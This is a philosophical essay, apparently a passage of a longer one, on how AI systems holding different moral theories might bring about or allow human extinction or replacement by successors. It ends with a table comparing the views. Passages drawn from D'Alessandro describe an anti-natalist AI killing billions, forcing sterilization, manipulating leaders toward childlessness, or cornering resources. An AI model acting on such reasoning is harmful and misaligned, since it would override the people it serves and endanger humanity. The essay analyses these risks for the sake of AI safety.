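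The outcome depends largely on whose wishes count and how much people would agree. Bostrom considers starting with the adults alive when someone builds the AI, and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include anyone else. In Yudkowsky's original version, the AI acts only where people would broadly agree. If half of people would want humanity to continue and half would prefer successors, the AI might do nothing, and in the example humanity would slowly die out.

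### A constraint, a reason and a permission

Three kinds of protection are easy to confuse here, though each can exist without the others. Suppose an old woman lives in a beautiful house and a developer wants the land. The law may forbid the developer to knock the house down. The house's beauty is a reason to keep it, with or without such a law. The woman may be entitled to keep living there, even if the land would do more good as a hospital.

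A moral constraint gives the strongest protection, but the familiar constraints protect people, not humanity itself. They don't forbid an AI from building successors on empty land while people happily die out. One could propose a further constraint against ending humanity, but none of the philosophers discussed above defends one, and even Frick claims only a pro tanto reason to keep humanity going, which other reasons could outweigh.

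A pro tanto reason to keep humanity going needn't make it wrong to let humanity end. Other reasons may outweigh it, as they surely would in Fanciullo's future of unending misery. Even a reason that nothing outweighs may not be a requirement. You have a reason to give a kidney to a stranger who would die without it, and the stranger would gain far more than you would lose, yet most people think you may keep both kidneys. Similarly, someone could have a good reason to have children for humanity's sake and still be entitled not to.

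This entitlement probably depends on how much she would have to sacrifice. Entering a burning building isn't too much to ask of a firefighting robot that heat can't damage. An AI that could keep humanity going with almost no sacrifice, for instance by running good nurseries, would have less of an excuse than a reluctant parent. So the same reason might leave every human being free to stop and still require the AI to help anyone who wanted to carry on. It wouldn't follow that the AI could raise new people from frozen embryos if everyone had decided against a new generation, since that would impose one on them.

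Permissions give humanity the weakest protection. Many non-consequentialists think people may give their own lives and projects more weight than these have impartially, so humanity may be entitled to carry on even if successors would be better. But one person's permission doesn't restrict what others may do, just as two people may both be entitled to run for the last seat on a bus. Humans may be permitted to use the earth's resources even if an AI is permitted to use them first. To be safe, people need a claim that the AI not interfere, and that claim is a constraint on the AI. A permission to carry on is also normally a permission to stop, and it gives the AI no reason to favor humanity's continuation.

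People may have reasons to carry on that aren't moral reasons. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that even if it were morally right for an AI to end humanity, we might have good enough reason to stop it. For example, extinction would wreck our long-term plans, and humanity's perseverance may make an incomparably great story. An AI that considered only morality would ignore such reasons. Under the permissibility proposal, they could still influence the AI by shaping what people want, but only when it chose among acts it hadn't excluded as wrong.

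### Moralities that favour extinction

It is natural to assume that an AI would be safe if it followed deontology, the family of theories built around duties and constraints. D'Alessandro thinks this is a mistake. Many deontologists accept that reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons to benefit them. He shows how this can lead to anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong. In paraphrase:

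1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Helping to cause pain is a way of harming, and helping to cause pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. Harmful acts are wrong unless the benefits are dramatically greater than the harms.
4. The benefits of being born aren't dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So having children is wrong.

Suppose a life contains 70 units of pleasure and 20 of pain. If harms count ten times as much as benefits, justifying the creation of that life would take 200 units of pleasure, so 70 is too few. If harms count only twice as much, 40 is enough. D'Alessandro considers lowering the weight on harms in this way, but he thinks the closer harms and benefits come to counting equally, the more the theory resembles consequentialism.

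The third premise is the most doubtful. The asymmetry is most convincing when one person suffers so that someone else can benefit. Most people apply it far less strictly when the same person suffers and benefits. For example, a parent may take a child on a long, tiring drive for a slightly better holiday, even if the beach isn't ten times as good as the drive is bad. Deontologists can therefore resist the conclusion without giving up the asymmetry, but an AI's designers might not think to build in this qualification.

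An AI that accepted anti-natalism wouldn't necessarily try to stop people from having children. Most deontologists think constraints are agent-relative, meaning that each agent must avoid breaking them but needn't stop others from doing so. D'Alessandro describes two ways such an AI could still be dangerous.

The AI might expect people to use it, or a later version of it, to create enormous numbers of new beings, for instance by settling the galaxy. Some philosophers hold that we should break a constraint now if that is the only way to avoid breaking it many more times later. An AI that agreed might kill about 10¹⁰ people to avoid helping to create 10²³ or even 10³⁸. This view of constraints is contested, and designers could choose another. D'Alessandro adds that an AI forbidden to do any wrong along the way might still allow itself to sterilize everyone without killing anyone, but forced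 sterilization seems to violate people's rights on any ordinary deontological theory.

The other danger, which is harder to dismiss, is that an AI that thinks procreation wrong may also prefer that fewer people have children. Trying to persuade people not to have them seems permissible on almost any moral theory. The AI might need to convince only a few leaders, who could then persuade or coerce everyone else. Or it might buy up much of what civilization depends on and refuse to sell at prices that people with children could afford.

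If persuasion worked, the result would look like the last generation case, and D'Alessandro would still call it a tragedy. He compares it to a suicide under social pressure, which can be terrible even though the person chose it. He also finds it hard to draw a principled line between manipulation and rational persuasion by someone extremely skilful. So although a test case can easily stipulate that nobody's rights are violated, this could be very hard to check if an AI had spent ten years arguing for childlessness.

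Other kinds of deontology also have problems. If it is wrong to impose serious harm on people without their consent, it may be wrong to have children, since nobody can consent to being born. Contractualism, at least as Finneron-Burns develops it, includes no objection to voluntary extinction, and D'Alessandro infers that a contractualist AI could persuade humanity to choose extinction without doing wrong by its own standards. The philosopher John Taurek denied that the number of deaths matters in itself. Some of his followers would toss a weighted coin to decide between saving a smaller and a larger group. If the choice were between losing everyone and losing half of humanity, this method would give a one-in-three chance of losing everyone.

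D'Alessandro doesn't discuss what would happen if the AI also accepted Frick's claim about humanity's final value. The AI would then have a reason to keep humanity going, but this might not be enough. The value of a great painting is a reason to save it from a fire, but it doesn't allow you to push somebody into the flames to reach it. If having children wronged them, humanity's final value wouldn't obviously make having them permissible. Defenders of humanity therefore have to reject the anti-natalist argument itself.

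People who find that their favourite moral theory recommends human extinction usually conclude that something is wrong with the theory. D'Alessandro thinks we can't rely on an AI to do the same. Whether we can depends on how the AI forms its moral beliefs, because an AI that treated people's considered judgments as evidence would have the same reason to doubt the theory as we do.

Designers could add a rule against ending humanity, but it would have to specify how much risk is allowed. Nearly every act has a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so a rule against any such chance would stop the AI from doing almost anything. If the rule forbids only chances above a certain size, somebody has to choose the cut-off, and the AI would still need a way to judge which of two forbidden acts is worse. Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution.

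D'Alessandro still thinks safety should come before moral alignment when the two conflict and the stakes are catastrophic. His best reason is that extinction is irreversible and we can't be very confident in the AI's morality. To trust it, we would have to be sure that we had picked the right moral rules, that training had instilled them, that the AI could apply them, and that the shortcuts it used when it couldn't were reliable. If each of these had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%.

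### Whose reasons they are

An AI without human attachments wouldn't have Scheffler's reasons of love, interest and valuation for wanting humanity to continue. It would be like a temporary doctor who has just arrived in a village and has no reason to hope that the village fête survives, but has good reason not to ruin it.

An AI might come to share these attachments. An article in the New Statesman (2020) gives philosophy, literature, sport and religion as examples of activities that have meaning partly because of their place in a story that runs across generations. An AI could take part in at least the first two. If it spent fifty years on a problem that humans had worked on since Plato, the meaning of its work might depend on a human future in much the way that the meaning of a human philosopher's work does. But if the AI felt nothing, it might protect humanity reliably without valuing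 it in Scheffler's sense, which involves emotions. If it had feelings, it might become just as attached to other AIs.

An AI without attachments can still respect people who have them. A nurse with no attachment to your mother knows that she matters to you and lets you sit with her after visiting hours. This respect gives the AI a reason not to end humanity as long as people would mind its ending. If everyone took Glover's drug, no one would be distressed, and the AI would lose that reason. Persuasion is especially worrying because someone persuaded to stop caring about humanity no longer has an attachment for the AI to override. A sensible rule would therefore forbid the AI from deliberately weakening these attachments, though it would be hard to say when honest argument breaks that rule.

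The permissibility proposal takes account of attachments more directly, because the AI acts on what people would want after reflection. But if people who knew more and thought more clearly would lose their special love of humanity, as Scheffler's sage does, the AI would follow the wishes of these wiser people rather than those of the people who actually exist. Scheffler thinks this love is a response to something valuable, so he would expect it to survive reflection, while utilitarians would probably expect it to fade.

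Handfield thinks the main reasons to prolong the species will be partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He also expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening humanity's end, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two. If he is right, an impartial AI would then disagree with the people it served about whether to prolong the species. Its makers could avoid this by giving it special duties to humans, like those of a guardian or a family lawyer, who may act for a client without asking whether someone else could make better use of the money. The AI would no longer simply do what is impartially best, but a non-consequentialist needn't think that doing what is right requires that.

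Frick's reason looks easier for an AI to share. He addresses it to each generation of human beings collectively, but presumably because only they have been able to act on it. If humanity is worth cherishing regardless of how anyone feels, anyone who can help preserve it, including an AI, has some reason to do so. But if humanity has final value only from a human point of view, as Williams's remarks suggest, the AI has no more reason to preserve it than his wise aliens do, and would again only have to respect the people who care.

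An AI that shared Frick's reason would still have to decide what counts as humanity's continuation. Finneron-Burns notes that Frick leaves this open, so the AI might count successors. It would also accept his Selection Requirement, which may favour happier successors.

### After successors exist

Cohen's conservatism favors valuable things that already exist, so it can justify protecting humanity from replacement by better successors, but not removing those successors to bring humanity back. Suppose humanity is worth 10 units, successors would be worth 12, and a replacement must be better by more than 5 units to justify losing what exists. An AI with this bias would keep humanity. But if someone else made the replacement first, and the AI could bring humans back from frozen cells only by removing the successors, it would keep the successors. They would already exist, and humans would be 2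 units worse.

It would do the same even if the replacement had been a mistake. If the successors turned out to be worth only 6, restoring humanity would be an improvement of 4, which is still not enough. Two AIs with the same values could therefore protect different species, depending on which one existed when their makers switched them on.

Some considerations soften this. If there is room for both humans and their successors, the AI could restore humans without removing anyone. Conservatism doesn't count against doing so, though it gives no clear reason to do it either, because bringing something back isn't keeping it. If the bias grows stronger with a thing's history, as Pugh and colleagues suggest, it would give the successors little protection in their first few years. Any surviving humans might also be attached to what they had lost, at least for a while. But if the successors are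 persons, the constraint against killing applies to them as much as to us, so the AI could hardly undo the change by force.

Frick's view has much the same implication, since the successors' civilization would plausibly have final value too. Conservatism and final value therefore matter most before anyone makes successors, and would matter very little to an AI that people built afterwards.

### The verdicts side by side

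In a 2025 paper on extinction caused by superintelligence, the philosopher Émile Torres sorts views about whether such extinction would be bad into three families. Equivalence views hold that anything bad or wrong about extinction lies only in how it comes about, so a painless and voluntary extinction needn't be bad. Further-loss views hold that there is also something bad about humanity no longer existing, whatever the cause. Pro-extinction views hold that it would be better if humanity no longer existed.

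Finneron-Burns's contractualism is an equivalence view. The welfare aggregation view and the views of Frick and Scheffler all imply a further loss if nothing follows humanity. Anti-natalism like Benatar's is pro-extinction. An AI that killed everyone would do something terrible on equivalence views, and on most further-loss views it would also destroy something valuable. Someone with a pro-extinction view could also object to the killing but welcome the result. If the AI peacefully helped humanity give way to flourishing successors, equivalence views would give no reason to object, and people with further-loss views would disagree about whether anything had been lost.

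The views divide in roughly the same way over the four test cases. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the view rather than stated by its defenders. "Favours" means that the view gives a positive reason for the change. No view in the table forbids peaceful replacement for humanity's sake.

| View | Violent replacement | Last generation | Peaceful replacement | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
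| Welfare aggregation | Favours it if the gain is large enough* | Counts against | Favours it if successors are happier* | Favours it if welfare rises* |
| Constraint against killing | Forbids, perhaps not at very high stakes | Silent* | Silent* | Silent* |
| Finneron-Burns's contractualism | Forbids | Silent if people choose it and are content | Silent on the same conditions* | Silent* |
| Scheffler's reasons | Counts against* | Counts against | Counts against, less if our culture continues* | Counts against if people would no longer love what humanity became* |
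| Cohen's conservatism, applied to humanity | Counts against* | Counts against* | Counts against beforehand, silent or opposed to reversal afterwards* | Counts against each change beforehand, then for keeping it* |
| Frick on well-being | Counts against* | Silent | Silent, or favours successors if someone will follow anyway* | Favours changes that improve lives* |
| Frick on final value | Counts against* | Counts against | Counts against, unless successors carry humanity on* | Counts against, unless the descendants carry humanity on* |
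| Debts to the past | Counts against the killing, silent on the succession* | Counts against | Silent if successors' lives are good* | Silent if lives stay good* |
| Anti-natalism from harm and benefit | Usually forbids, though an AI might make an exception to avoid its own later wrongs | Favours | Favours ending births, forbids making successors who can suffer* | Forbids having the children at all* |
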